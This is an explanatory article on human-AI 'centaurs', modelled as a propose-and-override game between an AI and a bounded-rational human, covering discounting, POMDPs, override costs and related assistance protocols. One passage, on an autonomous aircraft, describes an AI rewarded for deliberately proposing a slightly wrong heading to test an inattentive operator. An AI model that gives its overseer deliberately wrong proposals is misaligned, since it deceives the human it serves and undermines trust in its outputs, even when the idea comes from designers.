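# Human-AI centaurs as a sequential game with a bounded-rational human

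## What a human-AI centaur is, and the ideas its theory uses

A human-AI centaur is a decision-maker made up of one human and one AI working on the same task. Outsiders see a single sequence of actions, regardless of whether each one came from the human or the AI. Researchers who study centaurs want to know how the AI should behave when the human makes the final decision and sometimes judges poorly.

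The term "centaur" comes from chess. In 1997 the IBM computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. A year later, Kasparov played Bulgarian grandmaster Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, with each player using a PC running the chess software of his choice. Kasparov called the format "Advanced Chess" and described the match in a 2010 essay for the *New York Review of Books*. The software projected the consequences of the moves a player was considering, which caught tactical blunders and let him concentrate on strategy. The player still chose each move. Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 at ordinary rapid chess a month earlier, but with computers they drew 3–3. He thought the machines had cancelled his advantage in calculation, which is plausible, though six games is a small sample. Players came to call a human-computer team a centaur, after the half-human, half-horse creature of Greek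 myth. The language model named Centaur, which predicts people's choices in psychology experiments, is not a centaur in this sense.

In *Best-Response Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Bayes-adaptive POMDPs for Centaurs*, Çelikok, Oliehoek and Kaski (2022) apply the term "centaur" outside chess, to two agents who appear to others as one. Their design also requires that the AI be able to learn a model of how the human decides, and that the rules of interaction never take an option away from the human. The second requirement already held in León, where a player could ignore his engine. But Kasparov thought of moves and the engine checked them, whereas in this design the AI chooses an action first and the human accepts or replaces it.

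The running example is an autonomous car. The passenger likes vegan food best, then doughnuts, then noodles, and asks the car to drive to the nearest vegan restaurant. The shortest route goes past a doughnut shop. The passenger feels sure of resisting from a distance, but up close takes the wheel, stops for a doughnut and regrets it.

A car that plans as if its passenger were perfectly rational will always choose the shortest route, even past a doughnut shop, because the shop wouldn't tempt a rational passenger. The plan is optimal under that assumption, but the actual passenger won't let the car carry it out. A better plan is to turn off early and take a road that avoids the shop but adds two time steps. The passenger may well notice the detour and dislike it, but saving two steps may not be worth the effort of taking the wheel.

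In *Artificial intelligence can offset human frailties, leading to better decisions*, an account of the work for general readers by the Helsinki Institute for Information Technology (HIIT), Çelikok says the same problem occurs in chess, where grandmasters think they know better than their engines and override them. He made this remark in an interview and gives no data for it there, but it explains why his theory focuses on moments when the human and the AI disagree. To find the detour, the AI has to predict what the passenger will do and plan around it. Describing this exactly requires some standard formal tools.

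### Planning for one decision-maker

The basic model of step-by-step decisions is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set S of states, a set A of actions, transition probabilities T(s′ | s, a) for landing in state s′ after taking action a in state s, and a reward R(s, a). For the car, the state is its square on the street map, the actions are the turns it can make, and the reward is large at the vegan restaurant and slightly negative for each step of driving. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the current state and the action, so it doesn't matter how the car got to its square.

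A policy is a rule that gives an action for every state, such as "at this junction, turn left". The value function V(s) is the total reward a decision-maker can expect from state s onward when it follows the best policy. The action value Q(s, a) is the same total when the decision-maker first takes action a, which may be a poor one, and follows the best policy only after that. The two define each other:

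V(s) = maxₐ Q(s, a)

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + λ Σₛ′ T(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

Here λ is a discount factor, explained below and set to 1 for now. In an invented example, the vegan meal is worth 10, each step subtracts 1, and the car is at a junction three steps from the restaurant by the short road and five by the detour. Then Q is 7 for the short road and 5 for the detour, and V is 7. The gap V − Q for the detour is 2, which is the value lost by choosing the detour and acting optimally from then on. A human who dislikes a proposal can weigh this gap against the trouble of stepping in.

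Discounting means giving less weight to rewards that come later. An ordinary AI planner discounts exponentially, multiplying a reward t steps away by λᵗ, with λ a little below 1. Behavioural scientists find that a hyperbolic function, 1/(1 + γt), fits people better. Under this function, preferences can reverse as rewards move further into the future. HIIT gives the example of someone who prefers 10 dollars today to 20 tomorrow, but prefers 20 dollars in 101 days to 10 in 100 days. Suppose time is measured in days and γ is 7.5, a value that Çelikok and colleagues give to one of their simulated humans. Tomorrow's 20 dollars are then worth 20/8.5, or about 2.4, which is much less than 10 dollars today. But 10 dollars in 100 days are worth 0.013 and 20 dollars in 101 days are worth 0.026, so the person prefers to wait the extra day.

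No exponential discounter can do this. The ratio between two exponential weights depends only on the gap between the dates, so anyone impatient enough to take the 10 dollars today (λ below 0.5) would take the smaller sum in a hundred days as well. The doughnut works like the 10 dollars: far away it loses to the vegan meal, and from the next square it wins. (The recursion for Q above holds only for exponential discounting, so an AI that models such a passenger needs a different way to compute their values.)

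### Planning when something is hidden

In an MDP the decision-maker always sees the state. A partially observable MDP, or POMDP, drops that assumption and adds a set Ω of observations and a function O that gives the probability of each observation in each state. A standard example is a rover that should pick up good rocks and leave bad ones, but can judge a rock only through a sensor that gets noisier with distance.

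Since the decision-maker can't see the state, it keeps a belief b, a probability distribution over the states it might be in. After each action and observation it updates the belief by Bayes' rule:

b′(s′) ∝ O(o | s′) Σₛ T(s′ | s, a) b(s)

The sum applies the dynamics to the old belief. The factor O then gives more weight to states that made the observation likely, and rescaling makes the probabilities add up to 1. Values are now functions of the belief instead of the state, written V(b) and Q(b, a).

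The hidden part of the state can be something about a person rather than a rock. Suppose the car starts with a belief of 0.5 that its passenger is the kind who gives in to doughnuts, and that such passengers take the wheel near the shop 80% of the time, while other passengers do so 10% of the time (invented numbers again). If the passenger takes the wheel there, that one override raises the car's belief to 0.40/(0.40 + 0.05), or about 0.89.

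This generality makes the problem harder to compute. *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (2015) notes that efficient algorithms exist for solving an MDP with known dynamics, but nobody has an efficient algorithm for exactly solving a POMDP or an MDP with unknown dynamics. The AI half of a centaur can face both difficulties at once, because it is unsure about the human and the human affects what happens next. Approximation is therefore hard to avoid in all but the smallest tasks.

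### Adding a second decision-maker

In a sequential game, the players move in turn and the later mover sees the earlier move, as when one child cuts a cake and the other picks a piece. A best response is the policy that does best for one player, given a model of how the other behaves. If the child cutting the cake expects the other to take the bigger piece, the best response is to cut it evenly.

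The later mover has the easier job here because they can see what they are reacting to, while the first mover has to predict. In a centaur the AI moves first, so its choice depends heavily on its prediction of the human. At the junction, the short road is worth 7 only if the car stays in charge all the way. If a doughnut is worth 4 by the passenger's own considered ranking, and the passenger will take the wheel and stop for one after two steps, the short road yields 4 − 2 = 2. The detour still yields 5 if the passenger puts up with it, so it is the best response to this passenger. For a passenger who never touches the wheel, the detour would waste two steps. The AI's best choice therefore depends on its model of the human, even when the roads and rewards stay the same.

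The human may also be modelling the AI, including the AI's model of the human, and this nesting can continue forever. Çelikok and colleagues avoid the regress by treating each side separately and assuming that each has a good enough model of the other. Their approach depends heavily on what counts as "good enough", which raises the question of what a model of a human decision-maker should contain.

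### Bounded and computational rationality

Economists long modelled people as "economic man", who knows the relevant facts about his surroundings, has stable preferences, and can compute which option ranks highest. Simon (1955), in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, wanted to replace him with someone whose behaviour fits "the access to information and the computational capacities" that real organisms have. His main observation was that some of the constraints on a choice are within the chooser. An animal's top speed limits what it can do, and any account of its rational behaviour has to take that limit as given. Simon proposed treating limits on computation the same way, as part of the problem's definition.

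Simon used chess as an example. From a middle-game position, there are roughly 10²⁴ legal ways to play the next eight moves by each side. A player who looks only for a line leading to a clearly won position, and stops on finding one, can examine far fewer. Simon tried this on two positions and examined under 100 lines in each. This player accepts a good enough result without proving it is the best.

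Simon introduced the term "bounded rationality" in 1957, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*, and it now covers a wide range of accounts that depart from perfect rationality. Some of them drop optimisation and describe people as users of simple rules of thumb, which may be right as psychology. But the AI in a centaur has to predict how the human would react to proposals it has never made before, and a list of rules of thumb is awkward for that purpose. A model in which the human optimises under limits predicts a reaction to every proposal.

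Computational rationality is the branch of bounded rationality that keeps optimisation. Gershman, Horvitz and Tenenbaum (2015), in *Computational rationality*, start from a driver who sees a traffic jam ahead and has a few seconds before the last exit for miles. The driver can't work through every possible future of both routes, and so must also decide how long to think, how far ahead to look, and what to think about. They propose calculating the net value of a decision as its expected value minus a penalty for the computation behind it. The driver should stop thinking when further thought would add more to the penalty than to the expected value, so acting on a rough estimate can be rational.

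The same approach explains some familiar errors. There is evidence that people approximate Bayes' rule by sampling only a few hypotheses, which produces biases. One is the "garden path" effect, in which a reader keeps a first interpretation of a sentence after later words have ruled it out. Gershman and colleagues suggest that such fallacies may result from using limited resources well.

Lewis, Howes and Singh (2014), in *Computational Rationality*, put the idea in a form that a modeller can work with. What should a utility-maximising agent do in its environment, given the information-processing machinery it has? Whatever the best program that can run on that machinery would do. They took this answer from Russell and Subramanian (1995), whose *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* includes a cautionary chess program that always finds the right move but may take 10⁵⁰ times too long. On this view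 it is the program that is optimal, and the best available program can still make a bad choice on a particular occasion. Nor does the person have to have worked the program out. Practice, instruction or evolution may have supplied it. (Lewis and colleagues chose the word "computational" because "bounded rationality" had come to suggest a rejection of optimality.)

Çelikok and colleagues build on the view that people who seem irrational behave rationally by their own models of the task and under their own constraints. Given how steeply the car's passenger discounts the future, grabbing the wheel is optimal by their own judgment at that moment. The human and the AI can therefore disagree about the best action even if neither has reasoned incorrectly. *(Ir)rationality in AI* (2023) distinguishes behaviour that would be suboptimal whatever the agent's goal from behaviour that only appears irrational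 because the observer doesn't know the goal or has a different model of the game. The two can look identical to the AI, which sees the passenger grab the wheel in both cases.

One worry is that the theory is circular, because a modeller who chooses the limits cleverly enough can make any behaviour come out as optimal. Howes, Lewis and Singh (2014) concede that theorists in this tradition assume optimality without testing it, and revise their account of the limits when a prediction fails. In partial defence, Lewis and colleagues point out that the modeller derives the best program from the stated limits and the utility function, without consulting the behaviour to be explained, so the prediction can turn out wrong. They also say a model without limits should fail before anyone claims evidence for the limits.

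That defence is weaker for a centaur, because the AI infers the human's limits from the same behaviour it uses them to explain. The fair test is whether the inferred limits predict the next override. Çelikok and colleagues claim only that, given a good set of candidate models, the AI can find one that is useful for helping the human, even if it isn't the true one. A lot then depends on the candidates. *More Than Irrational* (2025) notes that earlier work in computational rationality had paid little attention to bounded memory in its general form. If every candidate model had perfect recall, the AI would presumably attribute a forgetful passenger's overrides to something else, such as temptation.

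## The rules of the game: who proposes, who decides, who pays

The AI in a centaur learns about its human mainly from overrides, so the theory has to specify when an override can happen and who is penalized for it. Çelikok and colleagues specify both in a short protocol that repeats at every time step.

### One round

The AI moves first and chooses an action, a_m (m for machine). The human sees this choice before anything happens in the world. They can then play a special action called "no operation", or noop, which lets the proposal through, or play some other action a_h, which replaces it. Exactly one action takes effect, and both players see which. Its name is the centaur action, a_c:

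a_c(a_m, a_h) = 𝟙[a_h ≠ noop] · a_h + 𝟙[a_h = noop] · a_m

The symbol 𝟙[…] equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise, so one of the two terms is always zero. If the car proposes to go straight on and the passenger does nothing, the car goes straight on. If the passenger plays "turn left", the car turns left, as if it had proposed that itself.

Only a_c affects the world, so the street map and its rewards work as they would for a single driver. With four possible turns at a junction, there are 20 combinations of a proposal and a response (counting noop), but the car still has only four possible moves.

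An override has a price for each player. The human pays c_h(s, a_h), which represents their own incentive to leave the work to the machine, such as the effort of taking the wheel. Usually c_h is a constant. It may vary with the situation, provided it never changes which action the human ranks first. (Otherwise a passenger might override with their second choice because it was less trouble.) The AI pays c_m(s, a_h), which can be negative, and then it is a reward. For one step, the two players receive:

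H: R_h(s, a_c) − 𝟙[a_h ≠ noop] · c_h(s, a_h)

AI: R_m(s, a_c) − 𝟙[a_h ≠ noop] · c_m(s, a_h)

The AI has to infer the human's c_h, while the designer chooses c_m. Because c_h isn't in the AI's payoff, the human's trouble matters to the AI only for predicting when the human will step in, unless the designer builds that trouble into c_m. With c_m = 0, the AI has no reason to spare the passenger a dozen overrides if the car ends up in the same place.

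In a car, it makes sense to avoid forcing the passenger to take control, so the designer would set c_m above zero. Suppose the detour from the earlier example were longer and worth only 1.8 to the AI, while the short road, with its doughnut stop, is still worth 2. An AI with c_m = 0 takes the short road and lets the passenger grab the wheel. With c_m = 0.5, the short road drops to 1.5 and the AI chooses the detour. (A penalty like this also gives the AI a reason to avoid corrections it needs.)

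Çelikok and colleagues suggest the opposite setting, a negative c_m, for an autonomous aircraft whose human operator is losing attention. This could reward the AI for safely triggering an override, which would bring the operator back to the controls. The AI might propose a slightly wrong heading that an alert operator would correct. If the operator misses the error, the aircraft flies that heading, so the AI should only propose errors that are harmless if missed.

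### The task, and each player's picture of it

The human and the AI can only disagree about a proposal if they see the task differently. Çelikok and colleagues start from an objective task model, OTM = (M, OPT). M is a POMDP describing the actual task, and OPT is the optimality criterion, the rule for adding up rewards over time. Solving this model exactly would give the best possible behaviour, but in general nobody has the model, including the AI's designer.

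Each player therefore uses a subjective task model instead. The human's is STM_h = (M_h, OPT_h) and the AI's is STM_m = (M_m, OPT_m). Any component can differ between them, and the 2022 work includes examples of three kinds of difference.

The car and its passenger differ only in how they discount the future. In the simulated version, the objective criterion is the undiscounted sum of rewards, while the AI discounts exponentially by a factor of 0.95 per step. The AI's criterion therefore differs from the objective one, as the passenger's does.

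In a second simulation, a player gathers food on a grid while keeping a shelter standing. Here the disagreement is about dynamics. Every move goes astray with probability 0.1, but the simulated human thinks the risk is higher, especially for diagonal moves, and so avoids useful shortcuts.

In the rover example, the human and the AI disagree about observations. The human thinks the rover's sensor is almost useless at a distance and wants to drive up to every rock. The AI, which is right about the sensor, would measure them all from the starting corner.

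The definitions also allow the players' rewards to differ, although both players have the same rewards in all three examples. The definitions don't assume that the AI is the better judge. When the AI's model is wrong and the human's is right, overrides can push the AI towards a better policy. Çelikok and colleagues assume that both models approximate the same objective task, so the models can't differ arbitrarily. The AI therefore has fewer kinds of human to consider, but these may not include a person with a badly mistaken picture of the task.

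### What the human can always do

Whatever the AI proposes, the human can choose any action as a_c. The AI therefore can't rule out any sequence of actions, and overriding it at every step is a legal strategy for the human. Some earlier work on time-inconsistent people proposed helping them by removing tempting options, as a car would if it locked its doors outside a doughnut shop. Çelikok and colleagues consider such measures unsuitable for an AI.

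The AI can still make an option harder to reach. If the car turns off early, a passenger who wants a doughnut has to notice the detour, take the wheel and drive back, at a cost of c_h for each override. The protocol also assumes that the human sees every proposal in time to respond, which is doubtful at motorway speed. If the human doesn't, the right to override is worth much less.

Roughly, the human overrides a proposal when the loss they see in it is bigger than c_h, the cost of overriding. At the junction the detour looked worse than the short road by 2, so a passenger with c_h = 3 would accept the detour and one with c_h = 1 would override it. If c_h is very high, the human accepts almost anything, including obvious mistakes. Automation researchers call this over-reliance "misuse". A very low c_h leads to "disuse", where the human overrides the AI over every small disagreement and the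 AI can hardly help.

Representing two well-known problems with one parameter is neat but coarse. A passenger who trusts the car and a passenger who is half asleep would both have a high c_h, though a designer would want to treat them differently. A low c_h also captures only part of disuse, because even when c_h is zero, a human gains nothing by overriding a proposal they would have made themselves. Representing someone who switches off a good autopilot because they enjoy driving would require a negative c_h, but the simulations keep it at zero or above.

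### Four other ways to divide the work

Other researchers have set the rules differently. In *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance*, Fern, Natarajan and colleagues (2014) let the assistant act on the world without asking permission. In *Multi-View Decision Processes*, Dimitrakakis, Parkes and colleagues (2017) have the AI commit to a whole policy in advance. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) study what researchers now call assistance games, where both players receive the same reward but only the human knows what it is. In *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems*, De Peuter and Kaski (2022) allow the AI only to give advice.

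| Protocol | Who moves first | Who can execute an action | Whose reward counts | What the AI knows at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Propose and override (Çelikok and colleagues) | The AI, at every step | The AI, unless the human overrides | Each player's own, minus that player's override cost | Its own task model, with only a prior over the human's model and c_h |
| Acting helper (Fern and colleagues) | They alternate | Both | The human's | The dynamics and how the human acts for each goal, but not the goal |
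| Commitment (Dimitrakakis and colleagues) | The AI, with a policy for the whole task | Both, with a human override in the intervention version | One reward, known to both | The true dynamics and the human's mistaken version |
| Assistance game (Hadfield-Menell and colleagues) | Both at once | Both | The human's, which both receive | The dynamics and a prior over rewards |
| Advice only (De Peuter and Kaski) | The AI, with a suggestion | The human | The human's | The dynamics and a family of human models, but neither the reward nor the biases |

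#### Acting without permission

In Fern and colleagues' model, the human first picks a goal, such as a dish to cook or a folder to open, from a finite list. The AI observes the state of the world and the human's actions, but not the goal. The AI therefore faces a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) whose hidden part, the goal g, stays fixed throughout the episode. After the human takes action a in state s, the AI updates its belief about the goal by Bayes' rule, using π(a | s, g), the probability that a person with goal g would take that action in that state.

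Fern and colleagues prove that the problem is PSPACE-complete even when the world is deterministic, so nobody knows an efficient algorithm for it, although it looks easier than a general POMDP. Their proof uses a human whose actions reveal nothing about the goal until it is too late, but real people's actions usually reveal more.

In the general model, the human can't veto the assistant's actions and can only respond to a wrong one on their next turn. Fern and colleagues also define a restricted version in which unhelpful actions do no harm, as when a doorman opens a door that nobody wants to use. Each human action has a matching helper action, which earns a bonus of 1 if the human then takes the action it matches and carries no penalty if they don't.

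The AI does well with the simple rule of offering the help that suits the largest share of the goals still possible, weighted by their prior probability. Each refusal then at least halves the total prior probability of the possible goals. If the offer suited half or more of that total, the refusal rules those goals out. If it suited less than half, the human's own action also suits less than half, because the AI had offered the most widely suitable action, and only the goals that the human's action suits remain possible. After n refusals, the total is at most 2⁻ⁿ. The true goal is never ruled out, so if its prior probability is p, there can be at most log₂(1/p) refusals. With 16 equally likely folders, the AI makes at most four wrong offers.

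This guarantee assumes the human always accepts useful help. The passenger near the doughnut shop doesn't, so a centaur's AI needs a richer model of the person.

#### Committing in advance

Dimitrakakis and colleagues had already penalized human overrides in 2017. In their intervention game, any human action except a null action cancels the AI's action and subtracts a penalty from the reward both players share. The AI therefore always takes this penalty into account, which it need not do under the 2022 rules. The players disagree only about the transition probabilities, which the AI knows and the human gets wrong.

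The order of play is also different, because this is a Stackelberg game. The AI first commits to a policy for the whole task, then the human observes it and picks the best response according to their own model. At each step the two act simultaneously, so the human knows the AI's policy but not the action it is about to take.

One simulation is a highway where faster lanes are riskier and the human overestimates the chance of an accident. Policies that allowed for the human's error did considerably better than a naive policy that assumed the human shared the AI's model. When the penalty for overriding the AI was small, the naive policy did even worse than following the human's mistaken plan, because the human forced that plan through anyway and each override added a penalty.

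Çelikok and colleagues object that people can usually see what a machine is doing but not its entire policy, and that it may be impossible to make people act as followers. Dimitrakakis and colleagues describe the human's best response as the endpoint of adaptation. That seems reasonable for someone who has used the same car for a year, but much less so for someone on a first ride. Commitment also makes planning harder. What the human does now depends on what the AI has committed to do later, so the current state no longer contains everything the planner needs, and the planning problem is NP-hard.

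The AI in these simulations is given the human's mistaken model. *Multi-view Sequential Games*, a preprint by some of the same researchers (Dimitrakakis, Jarboui and colleagues, 2017), reports experiments where the AI could help the human even when its beliefs about that model were inaccurate. In the 2022 centaur, the AI goes further and learns both the human's model and the override cost during play.

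#### Sharing a reward that only the human knows

An assistance game begins by randomly drawing a starting state and a reward parameter θ. Both players know the prior distribution, but only the human sees θ. At every step they act simultaneously, and both receive the reward R(s, a^H, a^R; θ), where s is the state, a^H is the human's action and a^R is the robot's. Neither player can override the other, because the state changes in response to both actions.

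Sharing the reward gives the human a reason to teach the robot. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which a human and a robot make paperclips, worth θ each, and staples, worth 1 − θ each. The human makes two items, then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. If θ = 0.49, two staples are worth 1.02 and one of each is worth 1.00, so a human working alone would make two staples. But the robot would then infer a strong preference for staples and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. By making one of each, the human gives up 0.02 and gets the robot to make 50 of each, worth 50. In the centaur simulations, the human has no reason to teach and overrides only to get a better action now.

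Finding the best pair of policies looks like a problem for two planners, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues reduce it to a POMDP with one:

1. Imagine a coordinator who sees everything the two players both see, but not θ.
2. At each step the coordinator gives the robot an action and gives the human a rule that assigns an action to every possible θ.
3. The human looks up the true θ in the rule and acts on it.
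4. The coordinator sees the action and updates its belief, giving less weight to values of θ for which the rule prescribed something else.

The hidden state is the pair (s, θ), so there are |S| · |Θ| hidden states, where Θ is the set of possible parameters. Any pair of policies in the original game has a matching coordinator policy that earns the same total reward. It also follows that, in some optimal pair, the robot needs only the current state and its belief about θ, and the human needs only those and θ itself. In a general team problem, the coordinator would have to track each player's private history of observations, so the hidden state space here is exponentially smaller.

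The reduction gives the coordinator a number of options that grows exponentially with the number of possible values of θ. At each step, it chooses the robot's action and one of |A^H| to the power |Θ| rules for the human. With four actions per player, this gives 4³ · 4 = 256 options for three values of θ and more than four million for ten. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) notes that exact POMDP algorithms take time exponential in the number of actions, which limits this approach to very small problems. The same paper notes that the solution is optimal only if the human is perfectly rational.

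Nobody can give a person such a rule either. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues admit that programming both players to follow a joint policy is "clearly infeasible in reality", though they think the policy might help train people to be better teachers. The difficulty remains in more recent versions of the game. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), the players take turns, starting with the human, and what the robot learns from an action still depends on the human's entire policy, including what they would have done with a different objective. A centaur's AI needs a good model of how the human actually behaves, but it doesn't need the human to follow a jointly optimal plan.

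#### Advice only

De Peuter and Kaski keep the human as the only one who acts. The AI suggests an action a′, and the human, who has thought of an action of their own, either switches to the suggestion or doesn't. From the AI's side, the world then moves according to

T′(s′ | s, a′) = Σₐ π̂(a | s, a′) T(s′ | s, a)

where π̂ is the AI's model of how the human responds to advice. This model depends on the human's reward function and biases, and the AI knows neither at the start. De Peuter and Kaski present this as an advance on the 2022 centaur, whose AI they describe as already knowing the reward function.

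They tested the idea on simulated people. One task was to plan a day trip by adding or removing sights, chosen from a list of 100. About half of the simulated planners had an anchoring bias and refused to consider adding anything more than 500 metres from their current route. From the 18th interaction onward, advised planners had significantly better trips over 75 runs than those using any alternative method, including one that learned the person's preferences first and then automated the rest. An assistant that inferred whether the planner had the bias also beat versions that assumed everyone had it or nobody did.

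The other task was managing stock for three products over 50 time steps, with 20 runs. People with advice earned 185.5 on average, against 123.7 without help. The best competing method, which observed the person for ten steps before taking over, earned 165.6. Automation given the true reward function earned 187.6, hardly more than people with advice.

De Peuter and Kaski attribute much of this advantage to people's ability to ignore bad advice, whereas a bad automated action changes the outcome. They also tried a hybrid that could either advise or act directly. In the trip task it was ahead of the alternatives after only eight interactions, but in the stock task it finished at 175.0, below plain advice. The hybrid is therefore most useful when the person has little time, but the person can't interrupt it when it acts badly. These results probably overstate how well the method works, because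 the assistant predicted the simulated people with the same kind of model that generated their behaviour.

In two later advice protocols, the AI decides when to stay silent. *More Than Irrational* subtracts a penalty from the AI's reward when it makes a suggestion, but not when it stays silent. In *When not to help* (2025), the AI chooses at each step whether to offer advice, and the human may ignore it. *When not to help* assumes the advice is always correct, so it can fail only when the human doesn't follow it.

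Advice and override both leave the final decision to the human, but a human who isn't paying attention carries on with their own plan under advice and accepts the AI's plan by default under override. An AI with a bad plan can therefore do more damage under override, while an AI with a good one can help someone who would never have asked for advice.

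## How a bounded-rational human is modelled

To predict an override, the AI needs a rule for how the human responds to a proposal. It also needs to know how the human values outcomes, because steep discounting, mistaken beliefs and limited time to think all change what the human sees as a loss.

### The machine-optimistic human

The human also has a planning problem. They have already seen the AI's proposal a_m, but what they gain by accepting it depends on what the AI will propose afterwards. Working that out exactly would take a full model of the AI, which Çelikok and colleagues think is too much to expect of a person. They instead assume a human who expects the AI to agree with them from the next step on, and call this the machine-optimistic human. They chose this shortcut because psychological research finds that optimism is one of the most common ways people simplify a decision.

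The assumption makes the human's problem easy to solve. Let V and Q be the values under the human's own task model, and b the human's belief about the state.

1. If the human plays noop, a_m takes effect and everything afterwards goes as they would have chosen. This is worth Q(b, a_m).
2. If they override with an action a, they get Q(b, a) minus the expected override cost E[c_h], averaged over the states they think possible.
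3. Their best override is the action they rank first, since the protocol doesn't let c_h change that ranking. That action's Q is V(b), so overriding with it is worth V(b) − E[c_h].
4. They override when this is more than accepting is worth.

The machine-optimistic human therefore overrides if and only if

V(b) − Q(b, a_m) > E[c_h]

Suppose the human thinks their own best action is worth 1.00 and the proposal 0.85. The gap is 0.15, so they override if doing so lowers their payoff by 0.10 and accept if it lowers it by 0.20. This gap is the loss the human perceives in accepting the proposal, and there may be no real loss.

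Under this rule, the AI can predict the human's response from their values, belief and override cost, without knowing any theory they might hold about the AI. But the human's optimism is often wrong. For example, a car might propose a detour at three junctions in a row, with a gap of 0.15 each time and an override cost of 0.06. An optimistic passenger overrides at the first junction, expecting no more detours, and then has to override twice more. The total override cost is 0.18, so accepting at the start would have been better. Optimism can also make a passenger underestimate the loss from accepting a detour, because they assume that the car will take the best road from there when it may have planned a second detour.

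### Adding noise

The rule is also deterministic. At a gap of 0.15, a human with an override cost of 0.14 always overrides and one with a cost of 0.16 never does. Real people are less consistent, and modellers usually represent this with the Boltzmann rule, a form of what economists call quantal response:

p(a) ∝ exp(κU(a))

Here U(a) is the utility of action a, and κ sets how reliably the person picks the better action. The person has some chance of picking any action, but mistakes that lose more utility are rarer.

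The exponential may look arbitrary, but *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* derives a more general version from a cost of thinking. Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2026), in *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose*, give the steps. The person starts with default probabilities q(a), which describe what they would do without any thought. Thinking lets them move to better probabilities p(a), at a price proportional to the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far p is from q. They choose p to maximise

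Σₐ p(a)U(a) − (1/κ) Σₐ p(a) log(p(a)/q(a))

The probabilities must add up to 1, so the derivation adds a multiplier μ for that constraint. Setting the derivative for each action to zero gives

U(a) − (1/κ)(log(p(a)/q(a)) + 1) − μ = 0

and solving for p(a) gives

p(a) ∝ q(a) exp(κU(a))

The solution is unique because the objective is strictly concave. If the default gives every action the same probability, q cancels out and the Boltzmann rule remains. As κ approaches zero, the person's behaviour approaches the default, however bad that is. Zhu and colleagues interpret a larger κ as more effort spent departing from the default.

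They use the formula for someone who accepts or rejects an AI's edits. (Their default leans further towards rejection for larger edits, to represent the effort of evaluating them.) With a centaur's payoffs, accepting is worth Q(b, a_m) and overriding is worth V(b) − c_h, so the ratio of the two probabilities gives

P(override) = σ(κ[V(b) − Q(b, a_m) − c_h] − log(q(accept)/q(override)))

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability. Take the gap of 0.15 again, with κ = 20 and an even default. An override cost of 0.10 now gives a 73% chance of an override and a cost of 0.20 gives 27%. At κ = 100 these become 99.3% and 0.7%, which is close to the machine-optimistic rule.

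The default q can represent habit. Suppose the passenger is used to letting the car drive, so that q favours accepting by nine to one. The 73% then falls to 23%. It would fall by the same amount if the passenger had no habit but an override cost of 0.21 instead of 0.10, because the habit adds (log 9)/κ, or about 0.11, to the effective cost. An AI that watches only overrides therefore can't tell the two apart while κ stays the same. It could if the passenger started paying more attention, because κ would rise and the habit would add less to the effective cost.

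### Discounting too steeply

Noise can't explain everything. The car's passenger doesn't stop for doughnuts at random but does it on every trip, at the same corner.

Hyperbolic discounting predicts that people will regularly plan to wait for a larger reward, then choose a smaller one when it is close. It multiplies the value of a reward t steps away by d(t) = 1/(1 + γt). A reward 1/γ steps away counts for half, so a larger γ means steeper discounting. At γ = 1, a reward of 10 after six steps is worth 10/7, or about 1.43, and a reward of 20 after nine steps is worth 20/10 = 2, so the person intends to wait for the 20. Five steps later, the smaller reward is one step away and worth 10/2 = 5, while the larger is four steps away and worth 20/5 = 4, so the person now prefers the 10.

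The parameter γ also predicts when a passenger will accept a detour. Suppose the 10 is a doughnut, the 20 is a vegan meal, and a detour delays the meal by two steps. If the car proposes the detour five steps early, the passenger compares 2 for the direct road with 20/12, or about 1.67, a loss of 0.33. If the car waits until the doughnut is one step away, the passenger compares 5 for the doughnut with 20/7, or about 2.86, a loss of 2.14. With an override cost of 0.5, which is more than the first loss but less than the second, the passenger accepts the early detour and overrides the late one. A low γ makes the discount curve nearly flat, and the reversal disappears. In Çelikok and colleagues' street map, humans with γ of 2 or more stop for the doughnut, and those with γ of 0.5 or less drive past.

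γ alone doesn't settle what the person will do, however. Economists distinguish naive people, who don't foresee their own reversals, from sophisticated ones, who do. The car's passenger is naive, being sure from a distance of resisting. A sophisticated passenger with the same γ might ask for the detour.

To calculate this passenger's values, Çelikok and colleagues use the fact that a hyperbolic discount is a weighted average of exponential ones:

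1/(1 + γt) = ∫₀¹ w(λ) λᵗ dλ, with w(λ) = (1/γ) λ^(1/γ − 1)

At γ = 1 all the weights are equal. The AI solves the task as usual for a grid of exponential discount factors λ and averages the resulting Q-values with these weights. For a fixed policy this is exact, apart from the error due to the grid. But each λ can have its own best policy, so the average can be higher than the value of any single policy. For the choice between 10 after six steps and 20 after nine, the average is about 2.085, while the better option is worth 2. This small error could matter for a passenger who is close to overriding.

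### Misjudging probabilities

People can also value the future sensibly and still be wrong about what will happen. In the food-gathering simulation, the human believes that a straight move fails with probability 0.1 + ε and a diagonal move with probability 0.1 + 2ε, when the true probability is 0.1 for both. At ε = 0.45, the largest value Çelikok and colleagues simulate, the human believes a diagonal move is certain to fail.

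A simplified comparison shows how ε affects the human's choice of route. One diagonal move replaces two straight ones, so suppose the human picks whichever they think is more likely to get them there without a mishap. At ε = 0.1, they estimate a 70% chance for the diagonal and 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% for the two straight moves, so they still take the diagonal. At ε = 0.3, they estimate 30% and 36%, so they take the straight moves. They switch at about ε = 0.22. Below that, the human misjudges the risk but chooses the same route as someone who judges it correctly, so the AI has nothing to correct.

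Psychologists call it maladaptive avoidance when people stay away from something useful because they overestimate the danger. With a negative ε, the model would instead predict a human who underestimates the danger and takes excessive risks. Çelikok and colleagues also cite experiments by Altshuler and Sarne (2018) suggesting that people misjudge an assistant's performance because they don't allow for how random the world is.

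The modelled human never revises ε. If the AI persuaded a real person to make a hundred diagonal moves and about ninety went well, the person would presumably become less afraid of such moves. A fixed ε is therefore most plausible for short interactions, or for risks so rare that people learn little about them from experience. Çelikok and colleagues list modelling humans who adapt as future work.

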